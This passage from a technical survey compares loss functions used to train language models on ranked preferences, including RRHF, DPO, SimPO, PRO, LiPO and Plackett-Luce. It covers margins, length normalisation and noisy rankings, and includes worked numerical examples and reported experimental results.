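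None of these ablations used a hinge loss. The closest evidence is Meng and colleagues' comparison of RRHF, which uses averages, with SLiC-HF, which uses totals. RRHF had the higher length-corrected win rate in three of four settings (31.3% against 26.9% in the clearest case) and was 0.2 points behind in the fourth. But SLiC-HF also has a margin, so length normalisation may not explain the difference. In Zhao and colleagues' original experiments, summaries grew from about 24 words after supervised training to about 38 after SLiC-HF. The PPO summaries used for comparison averaged 33 words, so totals can explain only part of that growth.

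The benefit is less certain for losses with a reference model. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) describes a version of DPO that weights some tokens more than others. Adding length normalisation to this version significantly worsened its results on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, two other tests of instruction-following. The paper argues that maximising the average reward per token undermines the total reward of the response. It also notes that dividing by length effectively lowers $\beta$, the factor that multiplies the score gap in DPO.

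For a response of 50 tokens, $\beta = 0.1$ on the total is equivalent to $\beta = 5$ on the average. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a language model, uses DPO with averages, on the grounds that gaps between totals partly reflect length and not quality, and sets $\beta$ to 5. Switching a loss from totals to averages without retuning $\beta$ changes the effective $\beta$ as well as the treatment of length.

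### Hinge and logistic penalties

The same scores can go into a logistic loss, which penalises a pair by $\log(1 + e^{\beta(p_i - p_j)})$. Its gradient with respect to $p_i - p_j$ is proportional to $\sigma(\beta(p_i - p_j))$, so it never reaches zero and grows with the size of the error. The table compares this gradient with that of RRHF's hinge loss, omitting the constant factor $\beta$ from the logistic values.

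| Pair | Worse score minus better | Hinge push | Logistic push, β = 1 | Logistic push, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| A–C | −0.3 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| A–D | 0.2 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| B–C | −0.6 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| B–D | −0.1 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| C–D | 0.5 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.99 |

With $\beta = 1$, B gets a net upward push of 0.25 and C a downward push of 0.16, whereas the hinge pushes B down and C up. The pairs that B already wins now push it up, which outweighs the downward push from its violation against A. With $\beta = 10$, B is pushed down and C up again, by amounts close to the hinge's.

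*RePO* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proved that, in general, the logistic weights approach the hinge's zeros and ones as $\beta$ grows. It also replaced SimPO's logistic loss with a hinge, keeping the average log-probabilities and the margin. On AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3-8B trained with the hinge won 51.1% of comparisons after length correction, and Gemma-2-9B won 66.6%. These results were about the same as SimPO's with a large $\beta$. SimPO's results improved steadily as $\beta$ was raised from 1 to 10.

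The share of pairs that contributed no gradient under the hinge also rose during training, from 48% at step 200 to 58% at step 400. Wu and colleagues regard this as useful filtering that limits overfitting, since the policy stops training on pairs it already separates well. However, they see it as a weakness that the hinge treats the remaining pairs equally, and they propose a hybrid that keeps the cut-off but gives larger errors more weight.

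They also point out that optimisers such as Adam rescale gradients automatically, so multiplying the whole loss by a constant has little effect. But in RRHF a supervised term contributes to the same update, so multiplying only the rank term would change the balance between the two.

*Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (2023) relates the logistic penalty to logistic regression and the hinge penalty to the support vector machine, a classifier whose boundary leaves a clear gap on either side. The logistic penalty assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. *Cal-DPO* (2024) notes that the hinge does not need this assumption, which could help where human choices do not fit the model. *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024) also lists a squared penalty and a perceptron penalty, which is a hinge without a margin, as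 in RRHF.

The more general assumption does not guarantee better results. In the RainbowPO experiments, Zhao and colleagues tried the squared penalty, which makes no Bradley-Terry assumption either, and the win rate fell from 41.9% to 39.5%. They did not test the hinge. On present evidence, the choice between hinge and logistic losses matters much less than the choice between averages and totals.

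### Scoring against a reference model

DPO scores each response relative to the reference model, so every gap in the example would start at zero. If DPO used all six pairs, each pair would start with a weight of one half. A would get an upward push of 1.5 and B of 0.5, while C and D would get downward pushes of 0.5 and 1.5. These pushes depend only on the ranking, not on the policy's current errors. On these relative scores, a hinge without a margin would start with zero loss on every pair, so it needs a margin for training to start.

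Subtracting the reference model's log-probability also cancels part of the length effect, since a long response has a low total log-probability under both models. Meng and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.59 between length and average log-probability after DPO, which falls between the values for SimPO with and without length normalisation. This helps explain why DPO lost less in the ablations.

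The drawback of DPO's score is that it depends on the reference model, while generation depends only on the policy's probabilities. Meng and colleagues found that in almost half of the training pairs that DPO's score ordered correctly, the better response still had the lower average log-probability. RRHF's score cannot have this problem because the loss compares the averages themselves.

A reference model also takes up memory and time. On eight H100 GPUs, SimPO ran about 20% faster than a standard DPO implementation and used about 10% less memory per GPU. DPO can avoid much of the extra memory use by running the reference model over the data before training and storing its log-probabilities, one number for each response if the loss uses totals. RRHF does not need this step. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that storing the log-probabilities in advance could let DPO match SimPO's memory use,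 though they say it is not standard practice.

A loss without a reference does not explicitly tie the policy to the starting model. Dumoulin and colleagues show the difference mathematically for the logistic loss with unlimited data. Suppose judges choose between two responses with odds given by a distribution $p^*$, so that a response twice as probable as the other under $p^*$ wins twice as often as it loses. Training on the policy's total log-probabilities then leads to $\pi_\theta = p^*$. DPO leads to a policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}} \cdot (p^*)^{1/\beta}$, which gives a response high probability only if it was also reasonably probable under the starting model. Recovering $p^*$ is better in theory, but it requires far more preference data than anyone has. With limited data, the reference supplies information about fluent text that the comparisons may not contain.

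Meng and colleagues acknowledge that SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while its output degenerates. They did not see this in well-tuned runs, and they attribute that to a small learning rate, varied training data and the robustness of large models. RRHF's supervised term is a further safeguard.

*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that Mistral-7B-Instruct lost an average of 3.27 points across seven tests of knowledge and common sense after training with SimPO, and 2.80 after training with DPO. That difference is small compared with the uncertainty on most of the individual tests. The gap was clear on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage. SimPO lost 7.47 points there and DPO lost 1.45. A version of DPO with length-normalised scores and an added term to preserve probability mass lost only 0.98 points on average. Standard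 DPO lost more even though it uses a reference model, so a reference model alone is evidently not enough to prevent such losses.

Experiments on response quality also leave it unclear whether a reference model helps. In *AMoPO*, adding one lowered the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 58.5% to 43.4% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 63.9% to 58.5% for the larger one. In the RainbowPO experiments, Zhao and colleagues subtracted only a fraction of the reference's score gap and made up the rest with a fixed margin. This mixture worked better than using either the full gap or the margin alone, and it raised the win rate of length-normalised DPO from 44.3% to 47.5%. But removing it from their full method lowered the win rate by only 1.1 points, and the version without it did slightly better under a second judge model.

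### The trained policy as a reward model

Because the rank term trains the policy to order responses by score, the trained policy can also rate responses written by others. Yuan and colleagues tested this on pairs from the Helpful and Harmless data by counting how often the response humans preferred had the higher average log-probability.

| Model | Agreement with human choice (%) |
|---|---|
| LLaMA | 45.09 |
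| Alpaca | 45.13 |
| Alpaca after PPO | 46.03 |
| Alpaca after RRHF | 61.75 |
| Separate reward model | 68.49 |

Before preference training, the models ranked pairs of responses less accurately than chance. PPO barely changed their accuracy, although its average reward for newly generated responses matched RRHF's. PPO adjusts the probabilities of responses the policy generates, so the policy can learn to write better responses without learning to rank responses from other sources.

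The RRHF policy agrees with human preferences in 61.75% of comparisons, which closes most of the gap to the separate reward model. Yuan and colleagues did not expect it to outperform the reward model, because it learned from that model's rankings rather than from human judgments. The reward model remains the better choice for ranking a new round of candidate responses.

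## Writing the rank term over the whole list

A pairwise rank term splits a ranking of four responses into six comparisons and treats them as independent. But they depend on each other, because if A beats B and B beats C, A must beat C. Six independent comparisons can turn out in 64 ways, of which only 24 match a ranking. The other 40 contain a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. An unweighted sum over pairs also penalizes a mistake about third place as heavily as one about first place, although the user usually sees only one response. A listwise loss replaces the sum with a single penalty on the whole ranking.

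### The Plackett-Luce model

Most listwise losses for language models start from the Plackett-Luce model. Plackett and Luce introduced it independently of each other, according to *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities* (2025). It describes a judge who builds a ranking from the top down. The judge picks the best response from the full list, sets it aside, picks the best of the rest, and continues until one response is left. At each pick, the chance of choosing a response is proportional to the exponential of its score. For $n$ responses numbered from best to worst, with scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$, the probability of the ranking is

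$$P(y_1 \succ \dots \succ y_n \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{n-1} \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{n} e^{s_j}}.$$

Taking the logarithm and reversing the sign gives the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}} = \sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\Big[\log \sum_{j=k}^{n} e^{s_j} - s_k\Big].$$

With two responses there is only one pick, and its probability is $e^{s_1}/(e^{s_1}+e^{s_2})$. Dividing top and bottom by $e^{s_1}$ turns this into $\sigma(s_1 - s_2)$, which is the Bradley-Terry model. Even in a longer list, the chance that A ranks above D is still $\sigma(s_A - s_D)$, whatever the scores of B and C. The two models give the same probability for any single pair but differ in how they combine the pairs.

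In the running example, with average log-probabilities as scores, the correct ranking takes three picks.

| Responses left | Correct pick | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | A | 0.23 | 1.46 |
| B, C, D | B | 0.41 | 0.90 |
| C, D | C | 0.38 | 0.97 |

The policy's total loss is 3.33. This is slightly worse than the loss of a model that scores all four responses equally, which would give each of the 24 possible orders the same probability and have a loss of $\ln 24$, or 3.18.

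The gradient also differs from that of the pairwise losses. The upward push on a response is the number of picks at which it is the correct choice (1 or 0) minus the sum of its probabilities over all the picks in which it is a candidate.

| Candidate | Hinge over pairs | Logistic over pairs, β = 1 | Plackett-Luce |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | +1.55 | +0.77 |
| B | −1 | +0.25 | +0.28 |
| C | +1 | −0.16 | +0.23 |
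| D | −2 | −1.65 | −1.27 |

Unlike the hinge, Plackett-Luce pushes B up, because B should be chosen in the second pick. D is the only response pushed down, because it is a candidate in all three picks and should be chosen in none. For a list of $n$ responses, the upward push on the best response never exceeds 1, while the downward push on the worst can approach $n - 1$, so long lists can push the worst response down much harder than they push the best one up.

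The same loss can train a reward model. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) applies it to human rankings of $K$ responses. Lambert notes that the early chat models Starling 7B and 34B used a loss of this type.

### PRO's repeated contrasts

PRO brought this idea to direct training of the policy. Song and colleagues started from the Bradley-Terry loss and enlarged it to a contrast between the best response and all the others, following InfoNCE, a loss from contrastive learning. That contrast contains no information about the order of the remaining responses. PRO therefore drops the best response, contrasts the second-best with everything below it, and repeats this until one response is left:

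$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PRO}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \log \frac{\exp(p_k / T_k^k)}{\sum_{i=k}^{n} \exp(p_i / T_k^i)} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}.$$

Here $p_i$ is the average log-probability per token, as in RRHF, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$ is the supervised loss on the best response. If every temperature $T$ is 1, the first part is the Plackett-Luce loss, so its value in the example is again 3.33.

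The temperatures are meant to restore the information that a ranking discards. Song and colleagues argue that a response only slightly worse than the current best deserves a light penalty and a much worse one a heavy penalty. They set each temperature from the difference between two rewards:

$$T_k^i = \frac{1}{r_k - r_i} \;\; (i > k), \qquad T_k^k = \min_{i>k} T_k^i.$$

For the contrast between A and the rest, the reward differences are 1.0, 1.5 and 3.0, so the temperatures are 1 for B, 0.67 for C and 0.33 for D. A's temperature is the smallest of these, 0.33.

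| Candidate | Score | Temperature | Score ÷ temperature | Share of the denominator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.2 | 0.33 | −3.6 | 5% |
| B | −0.9 | 1 | −0.9 | 69% |
| C | −1.5 | 0.67 | −2.25 | 18% |
| D | −1.0 | 0.33 | −3.0 | 8% |

The loss on this contrast rises from 1.46 to 3.07, and the loss on the whole list rises from 3.33 to 5.75. But the penalties do not follow the intended pattern. Average log-probabilities are negative, so dividing a response's score by a small temperature makes it more negative and shrinks the response's share of the denominator. The contrast pushes B down by 0.69 and D by only 0.25, compared with 0.31 and 0.28 without temperatures. The intended pattern appears only when the policy already gives the responses high probability, so that their scores are close to zero.

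The temperatures also make the upward push on A, at 2.86, far larger than the three downward pushes combined. The loss therefore no longer depends only on the gaps between scores, and it also decreases when A simply becomes more probable. This overlaps with the role of the supervised term and may explain why Song and colleagues saw a severe drop in reward only when they removed both the temperatures and the supervised term.

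### PRO against RRHF and DPO

The experiment in which Song and colleagues varied the source of the third response also included DPO. The table gives the average rewards.

| Responses for each prompt | DPO | RRHF | PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset pair | 52.75 | 52.25 | 55.35 |
| Dataset pair and one from Alpaca | 59.27 | 55.39 | 58.72 |
| Dataset pair and one from ChatGPT | 64.10 | 63.12 | 67.97 |

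PRO leads in two of the three settings, and DPO leads when the third response comes from Alpaca. Song and colleagues attribute RRHF's lower rewards on longer rankings to its reliance on pairs, which they say misses differences across the whole list.

The results for rankings of two weaken that explanation. With only two responses, PRO's contrast is just a pairwise logistic loss, yet PRO is already 3.1 points ahead of RRHF. Adding a third response increases the lead only to 3.3 points if the response comes from Alpaca and 4.9 if it comes from ChatGPT. Most of the advantage must come from other differences between the methods, such as the logistic penalty, the temperatures or the much smaller weight on the supervised term. The later contrasts seem to add little, since removing all but the first lowered PRO's score by only 0.2 to 0.6 points on rankings of three.

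PRO's lead on the original pairs is also uneven. It scored 62.96 to DPO's 54.43 on the harmlessness prompts, but DPO scored higher on one of the three sets of helpfulness prompts, 50.13 to 48.51. Human annotators compared responses from this version of PRO with the dataset's preferred responses and found them about equal. PRO won 22.5% of the comparisons, tied 56.25% and lost 21.25%.

### The ranking form of DPO

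DPO extends to rankings by the same substitution that produced its pairwise loss. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) replaces the reward in the Plackett-Luce loss with DPO's score, $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The part of the reward that depends only on the prompt cancels at every pick, as it does for a single pair. With two responses, the loss is the ordinary DPO loss.

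All the scores are zero at the start of training, so the loss on four responses is 3.18 however well the policy ranks them. The first update pushes A up by 0.75 and B up by 0.42, and pushes C down by 0.08 and D down by 1.08 (all multiplied by $\beta$). The pairwise version is symmetric between the top and the bottom of the list, with pushes of 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5.

Suppose again that training raises A's total log-probability from −60 to −55, lowers D's from −20 to −21, and leaves B and C unchanged. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls from 3.18 to 2.73, even though D is still more probable than A. DPO's score therefore still has this weakness when the loss uses the whole list.

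### LiPO and the weighting of pairs

In the Google study *LiPO*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024) point out that the original DPO work mentioned the ranking form but did not test it. They apply learning to rank, the field that trains search engines to order documents, and treat the prompt as the query and the responses as the documents. Each response has a quality label $\psi$ between 0 and 1 and a DPO-style score from the policy. Any function that compares labels with scores can serve as the loss, including pairwise logistic losses, hinge losses and Plackett-Luce.

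They criticise existing losses for ignoring the size of the labels. A list with labels 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 looks the same to a Plackett-Luce loss as one with labels 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. Their preferred loss, LiPO-λ, borrows a solution from web search and weights each pair in a logistic loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\lambda} = \sum_{\psi_i > \psi_j} \Delta_{ij} \log\big(1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}\big), \qquad \Delta_{ij} = \big|2^{\psi_i} - 2^{\psi_j}\big| \cdot \left|\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_i)} - \frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_j)}\right|.$$

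The first factor grows with the difference in quality. In the second, $\tau_i$ is the position of response $i$ when the responses are sorted by the policy's own scores, so the weights change during training. The product is the amount by which discounted cumulative gain (DCG) would change if the two responses swapped positions. DCG, a standard measure of search results, gives most credit for placing good items near the top.

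Rescaling the example's rewards to the range 0 to 1 gives labels of 1 for A, 0.67 for B, 0.5 for C and 0 for D. If average log-probabilities are used as the scores, the policy's order is B, D, A, C, with B first and A third. For the pair A–B, the first factor is $2^1 - 2^{0.67} = 0.41$. With base-2 logarithms, the second is $|0.5 - 1| = 0.5$, so the weight is 0.21. (Another base would multiply all the weights by the same constant.) The pair A–D differs much more in quality, with a first factor of 1, but its weight is only 0.13 because the two responses are adjacent in the policy's order and LiPO-λ prioritises correcting the top of the list.

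### Lists and pairs in LiPO's experiments

Liu and colleagues compared the losses on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues. A 770-million-parameter model wrote eight responses per prompt. An 11-billion-parameter ranking model compared every pair of responses, and each response's average chance of winning became its label. The pairwise losses used every pair in the list, so all the methods trained on the same responses. The table gives the percentage of the trained model's outputs that a separate judge, PaLM 2, preferred to the dataset's reference responses.

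| Loss | Reddit summaries | Dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge over all pairs | 67.16 | 42.07 |
| Logistic over all pairs (DPO) | 67.09 | 44.80 |
| Plackett-Luce (ranking DPO) | 67.13 | 43.25 |
| LiPO-λ | 68.26 | 47.90 |

Plackett-Luce did no better than the logistic loss over pairs. Liu and colleagues also label the Plackett-Luce result PRO, but it lacks PRO's average log-probabilities, temperatures and supervised term, so it is a test of ranking DPO. LiPO-λ came first on both tasks, though its lead on summaries was within the margin of error. Losses that fitted each response's label separately did much worse, scoring at most 49.28% on summaries and 25.72% on dialogues.

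Human raters compared the outputs of three methods side by side. For summaries, they chose LiPO-λ in 40% of comparisons, pairwise DPO in 19% and ranking DPO in 16%. For dialogues, the shares were 27%, 20% and 20%. Another test used human rankings of three responses from the OpenAssistant dataset, and on it LiPO-λ scored 27.10%, pairwise DPO 25.48% and ranking DPO 23.54%. With only 155 validation prompts, the gap between LiPO-λ and pairwise DPO is two or three prompts.

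Liu and colleagues also varied the number of responses per prompt in the summary task. Most losses, including those that broke the lists into pairs, gave better results with more than two responses per list. Only LiPO-λ kept giving better results as the lists became longer.

LiPO-λ is a weighted sum over pairs, and with equal weights it reduces to DPO over all pairs. Its success therefore supports weighting pairs by quality and position, rather than replacing them with the Plackett-Luce model, which did worse than equally weighted pairs in most of the comparisons, usually by a small amount.

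### Training on a ranking metric

*Ordinal Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and Yin, 2024) trains directly on normalised DCG (NDCG), which divides the DCG of the policy's order by the highest possible DCG. In the example, the policy's order B, D, A, C gives a DCG of 1.27 and the correct order gives 1.58, so the NDCG is 0.80.

This number cannot be used directly as a loss, because a small change in a score usually leaves the order unchanged, which makes the gradient zero almost everywhere. Zhao and colleagues replace the sort with a smooth approximation. For each position in the ranking, they compute the probability that each response belongs there and use the average gain under those probabilities. A temperature controls how closely the approximation matches a true sort. Closer approximations gave worse models, probably because they bring back the flat regions that give no training signal.

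Their experiments compare list and pair losses on nearly equal data. Each prompt had the same eight responses, ranked by a reward model. The table shows win rates against the supervised starting model. The last column averages the win rates from AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and two reward models.

| Loss | Qwen2-0.5B, AlpacaEval | Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval | Mistral-7B, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best against worst only | 57.95 | 74.75 | 67.38 |
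| Best against each of the others | 58.74 | 86.69 | 79.23 |
| All pairs, logistic | 57.23 | 82.79 | 78.25 |
| All pairs, hinge with a margin | 61.00 | 83.27 | 79.28 |
| Pairs with LiPO-λ's weights | 58.72 | 86.13 | 80.71 |
| Plackett-Luce | 57.05 | 83.46 | 79.35 |
| Smoothed NDCG | 61.64 | 87.54 | 80.85 |

For Mistral, using more than two of the eight responses raised the average by more than ten points. The choice of loss among those using more than two responses mattered much less. In every column, Plackett-Luce scored within about a point of the logistic loss over all pairs. The NDCG loss came first in all three columns, but its lead over LiPO-λ's weights was only 0.14 points on average for Mistral. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, which implies a standard error of about 1.2 points for the larger model, so most of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

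All pairs and Plackett-Luce also take about the same computing time here, because both require the policy to process all eight responses and the arithmetic that follows is negligible. Neither this experiment nor LiPO's shows a clear advantage for Plackett-Luce over pairs, given equal data and roughly equal computing time.

### Hard negatives and the cost of long lists

Training is faster if the pairwise loss uses only two responses from a longer list. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *HPS*, measured this with Llama3-8B. Training took 168.4 hours with Plackett-Luce losses and 62.8 hours with pairwise losses on the best and worst responses, so pairwise training could have processed roughly 2.7 times as much data in the time the list loss needed. The DPO versions earned nearly equal rewards on the Helpful and Harmless data, 0.430 for the list and 0.431 for the pair. Twenty human raters scored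 answers to 30 questions and gave the list version 3.69 out of 5 and the pairwise version 3.82.

Zou and colleagues also object to Plackett-Luce on safety grounds. If only A is acceptable and the other three responses are harmful to different degrees, the loss still trains the policy to prefer B to C and C to D. In the example it pushes both B and C up. Their alternative, Hard Preference Sampling, keeps only the contrast between the best response and the rest, and concentrates on negatives with high rewards, which are the hardest to distinguish from the best response. To save time, each training step samples a single negative, with probability

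$$q(y_i) = \frac{e^{\gamma r_i}}{\sum_{j \geq 2} e^{\gamma r_j}}.$$

With $\gamma = 1$, the method would choose B 57% of the time, C 35% and D 8%. In the experiments, $\gamma$ increased from −5 to 5 during training. Almost every negative would be D at −5, and 92% would be B at 5, so training moves from easy contrasts to hard ones. Training took 64.4 hours, and the human raters scored the result 3.93.

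This weighting conflicts with LiPO-λ's, which gives more weight to pairs with a large difference in quality. Hard negatives make sense when every response except the best is unacceptable. When B is only slightly weaker than A, or when the ranker may have put A and B in the wrong order, the method puts most of its weight on suppressing a good response. The human evaluation is too small to show which situation is more common. On the second dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, the DPO version with hard negatives had a slightly lower reward (0.407) than the pairwise version (0.417) or the list version (0.412).

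### Longer rankings in theory

A long ranking contains more information than a single comparison, so it should reduce the number of prompts needed, but this has been difficult to prove. The error bound that Zou and colleagues derive for Plackett-Luce grows with the square of the list length, while the bound for their own loss grows linearly. These are upper bounds, so the looser one does not prove that Plackett-Luce performs worse.

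*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) describes a more favourable result by Lee, Yi and Oh, who proved that longer rankings can improve sample efficiency under the Plackett-Luce model. However, they found that breaking the rankings into Bradley-Terry pairs took less computation and performed better in practice. The paper also reports work by Xu and Kankanhalli, who found that when preferences are nearly certain, a tiny change in one comparison can cause large changes in others under both models, though Plackett-Luce is provably less sensitive.

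### Noisy and tied rankings

A full ranking of four responses includes judgements that a best-and-worst pair avoids, such as whether B is better than C, and these are often the least reliable. Wu and colleagues tested how much ranking errors matter on UltraFeedback, which has four responses per prompt. They corrupted the training rankings by either swapping the two responses with the closest ratings or moving a lower-ranked response to first place. They then used clean rankings to measure Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. In the running example, three pairs are right and three are wrong, so τ is 0.

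| Training rankings, Qwen3-8B | DPO on chosen and rejected | Plackett-Luce | Robust Plackett-Luce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 |
| Closest pair swapped in every ranking | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 |
| Wrong response first in 40% of rankings | 0.302 | 0.321 | 0.329 |
| Wrong response first in every ranking | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 |

Swapping near-ties did limited damage. When every ranking contained one such swap, Plackett-Luce's score fell by 0.040 and DPO's by 0.035. A false winner is much worse, because the first pick compares the winner with the whole list. Plackett-Luce scored higher than DPO in all four rows, but DPO was trained on only one pair per prompt, while the test measured the order of all four responses. With the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, DPO was slightly ahead on clean data, at 0.298 against 0.288.

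The robust version allows for some chance $\rho$ that the recorded ranking is wrong. It mixes the ordinary loss with the loss on the worst possible ranking:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rob}} = (1-\rho)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}}(\text{recorded ranking}) + \rho \max_{\text{rankings}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}}.$$

Wu and colleagues proved that the worst ranking is always the reverse of the policy's own order, so one sort finds it without checking all 24 orders. With the example's average log-probabilities as scores, the worst ranking is C, A, D, B, with a loss of 3.78. At $\rho = 0.05$, the setting used in the table, the combined loss is 3.36. Its second part grows as the policy becomes more confident, which discourages very large score gaps. The correction made little difference except under the most severe corruption, and at $\rho = 0.10$ it often did worse than plain Plackett-Luce.

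The Plackett-Luce model assumes a strict order, so ties need a different treatment. If the ranker cannot separate B from C, the loss can use the sum of the probabilities of both orders, A-B-C-D and A-C-B-D. The loss in the example is then 2.77, and neither order counts as an error. But a tie among ten responses has more than 3.6 million orders. *Mult-DPO* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, describes the full sum as infeasible even for ties of moderate size. According to *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026), Mult-DPO instead minimises a simpler multinomial loss that is never smaller than the exact one.

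Other methods use only the comparisons considered reliable. When the best response is known and the rest have no order, *STAIF* (2026) keeps only the first pick of the Plackett-Luce model, which would leave a loss of 1.46 in the example. With several automatic checkers, a Pareto ranking places one response above another only if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. It leaves a pair undecided if, for instance, one response is more accurate and the other safer. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) instead builds a target distribution over the responses from their reward values, without a ranking model. At a temperature of 1, the softmax of the example's rewards would give A a target of 0.61, B 0.22, C 0.14 and D 0.03. Two responses with equal rewards would receive equal targets.

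Noise in the ranking also affects whether it is worth sampling more responses during training. Wu and colleagues had the current policy write either two or four responses to each prompt, and a reward model ranked them. GPT-4 then compared the trained model's answers with the dataset's preferred responses. Qwen3-8B won 25.0% of comparisons when trained on pairs and 23.8% when trained on lists of four. Qwen3-0.6B won 7.8% and 5.9%. The robust correction raised the best results for lists to 28.9% and 10.5%. It also raised the results for pairs, to 27.7% and 10.2% with the same values of $\rho$. With the correction, doubling the number of sampled responses gained 1.2 points for the larger model and 0.3 for the smaller one.

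## Setting a margin

A margin makes training continue after a pair's order is correct, which prevents ties like those that RRHF's rank term left in the worked example. Researchers fix the margin in advance as a target, either a number or a rule, while the actual score gap changes at every training step. With a hinge loss, training pushes the two scores apart until the better response $i$ scores higher than the worse response $j$ by the margin $m_{ij}$.

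### The forms a margin takes

The simplest margin is a constant, $m_{ij} = \delta$. In SLiC-HF, Zhao and colleagues set $\delta = 1$ on total log-probabilities, so the better summary had to be at least 2.7 times as probable as the worse one.

BRIO's margin grows with the distance in rank. For responses ranked $i$ and $j$, with $i < j$, the margin is $m_{ij} = \mu\,(j - i)$. The best response must therefore score at least $\mu$ higher than the second and $3\mu$ higher than the fourth.

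The original SLiC experiments included what Zhao and colleagues called the margin loss, in which the margin grows with the difference in quality, $m_{ij} = \kappa\,(q_i - q_j)$. They measured quality $q$ by a candidate's similarity to the reference text, but rewards from a reward model could be used instead. Wang and colleagues' weighting and PRO's temperatures also use reward differences, but a weight scales the gradient from a violated pair, while a margin sets the gap at which that gradient becomes zero.

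SimPO puts a constant $\gamma$ inside a logistic loss:

$$\log\big(1 + e^{\gamma - \beta(p_i - p_j)}\big).$$

Dividing $\gamma$ by $\beta$ converts it into units of the score, so $\gamma = 1$ with $\beta = 10$ corresponds to a margin of 0.1. Raising $\beta$ without changing $\gamma$ therefore shrinks the margin.

The table applies the three hinge versions to the running example, with average log-probabilities as scores.

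| Pair | Score gap | No margin | Constant 0.2 | 0.1 per rank | 0.1 per point of reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| A–C | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A–D | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B–C | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B–D | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| C–D | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| Total | | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.65 |

Setting BRIO's margin to 0.1 per rank raises the loss from 1.0 to 1.6. Each of the three violated pairs adds more to the loss, and the B–D pair now contributes as well. The policy correctly scores B above D, but only by 0.1, and the margin for candidates two ranks apart is 0.2.

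Without a margin, the pushes on A, B, C and D are +2, −1, +1 and −2. The extra pair, B–D, pushes B up and D down, so the totals become +2, 0, +1 and −3, and B, the second-best response, no longer loses probability.

The scores move in steps of 0.1, as before, first to −1.0, −0.9, −1.4 and −1.3, and then to −0.9, −1.0, −1.3 and −1.4. The loss is now zero, and all four responses are in the right order, each at least 0.1 ahead of the next.

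A logistic loss depends less on its margin because it keeps pushing the two scores apart after their order is correct. The margin mostly affects pairs whose scores are close. With $\beta = 10$, adding a margin of $\gamma = 1$ raises the push on B–D from 0.27 to 0.50, but it raises the push on A–B, which is clearly in the wrong order, only from 0.95 to 0.98.

### Constant and rank-based margins have the same end point

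If the loss uses every pair, a constant margin of 0.1 and a margin of 0.1 per rank reach zero loss for the same scores. Both require each response to beat the next by at least 0.1. For responses ranked A to D, this means A leads C by at least 0.2 and D by at least 0.3, which already satisfies the rank-based margin. The two differ only during training, when the rank-based margin keeps distant pairs contributing to the loss for longer.

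The required spread also grows with the length of the list. At 0.1 per rank, the best of four responses has to lead the worst by 0.3, and the best of sixteen has to lead by 1.5. With a lead of 1.5 in average log-probability, the best response's typical token is about 4.5 times as probable as the worst one's.

The published code adds a further difference. *BRIDO* (Lee, Goka and Ko, 2025), which presents a summarisation method derived from BRIO, prints a ranking function built on BRIO's code. The function averages the penalties of all pairs one rank apart, does the same for pairs two ranks apart and so on, then adds up the averages. The example's loss is then 0.88 instead of 1.6. The change in total matters little, but A–D, the only pair three ranks apart, now counts three times as much as A–B. With sixteen candidates, the pair made up of the best and worst would count fifteen times as much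 as a pair of neighbours. Anyone who reimplements the loss from the formula alone will get a different balance between near and distant pairs.

### Totals, averages and the size of the margin

The meaning of a margin depends on the score it applies to. A gap of 1.0 between two total log-probabilities is small, but the same gap between two per-token averages means that each token of the better response is typically 2.7 times as probable as a token of the worse one. For two responses of 50 tokens, that is a gap of 50 between the totals.

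If SLiC-HF's margin of 1.0 were used in a loss on averages, all six pairs in the example would be active, because no gap exceeds 0.6, and the loss would be 6.0. The pushes would stay at +3, +1, −1 and −3 until some gap reached 1.0, whatever the policy had already learned. Reaching zero loss would require A to lead D by 3.0, which makes D's typical token about 20 times less probable than A's. Log-probabilities cannot rise above zero, so much of that gap would have to come from lowering the worse responses.

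The opposite mistake is less dangerous, because a margin of 0.1 on total log-probabilities only requires the better response to be about 10% more probable than the worse one, which is almost the same as no margin.

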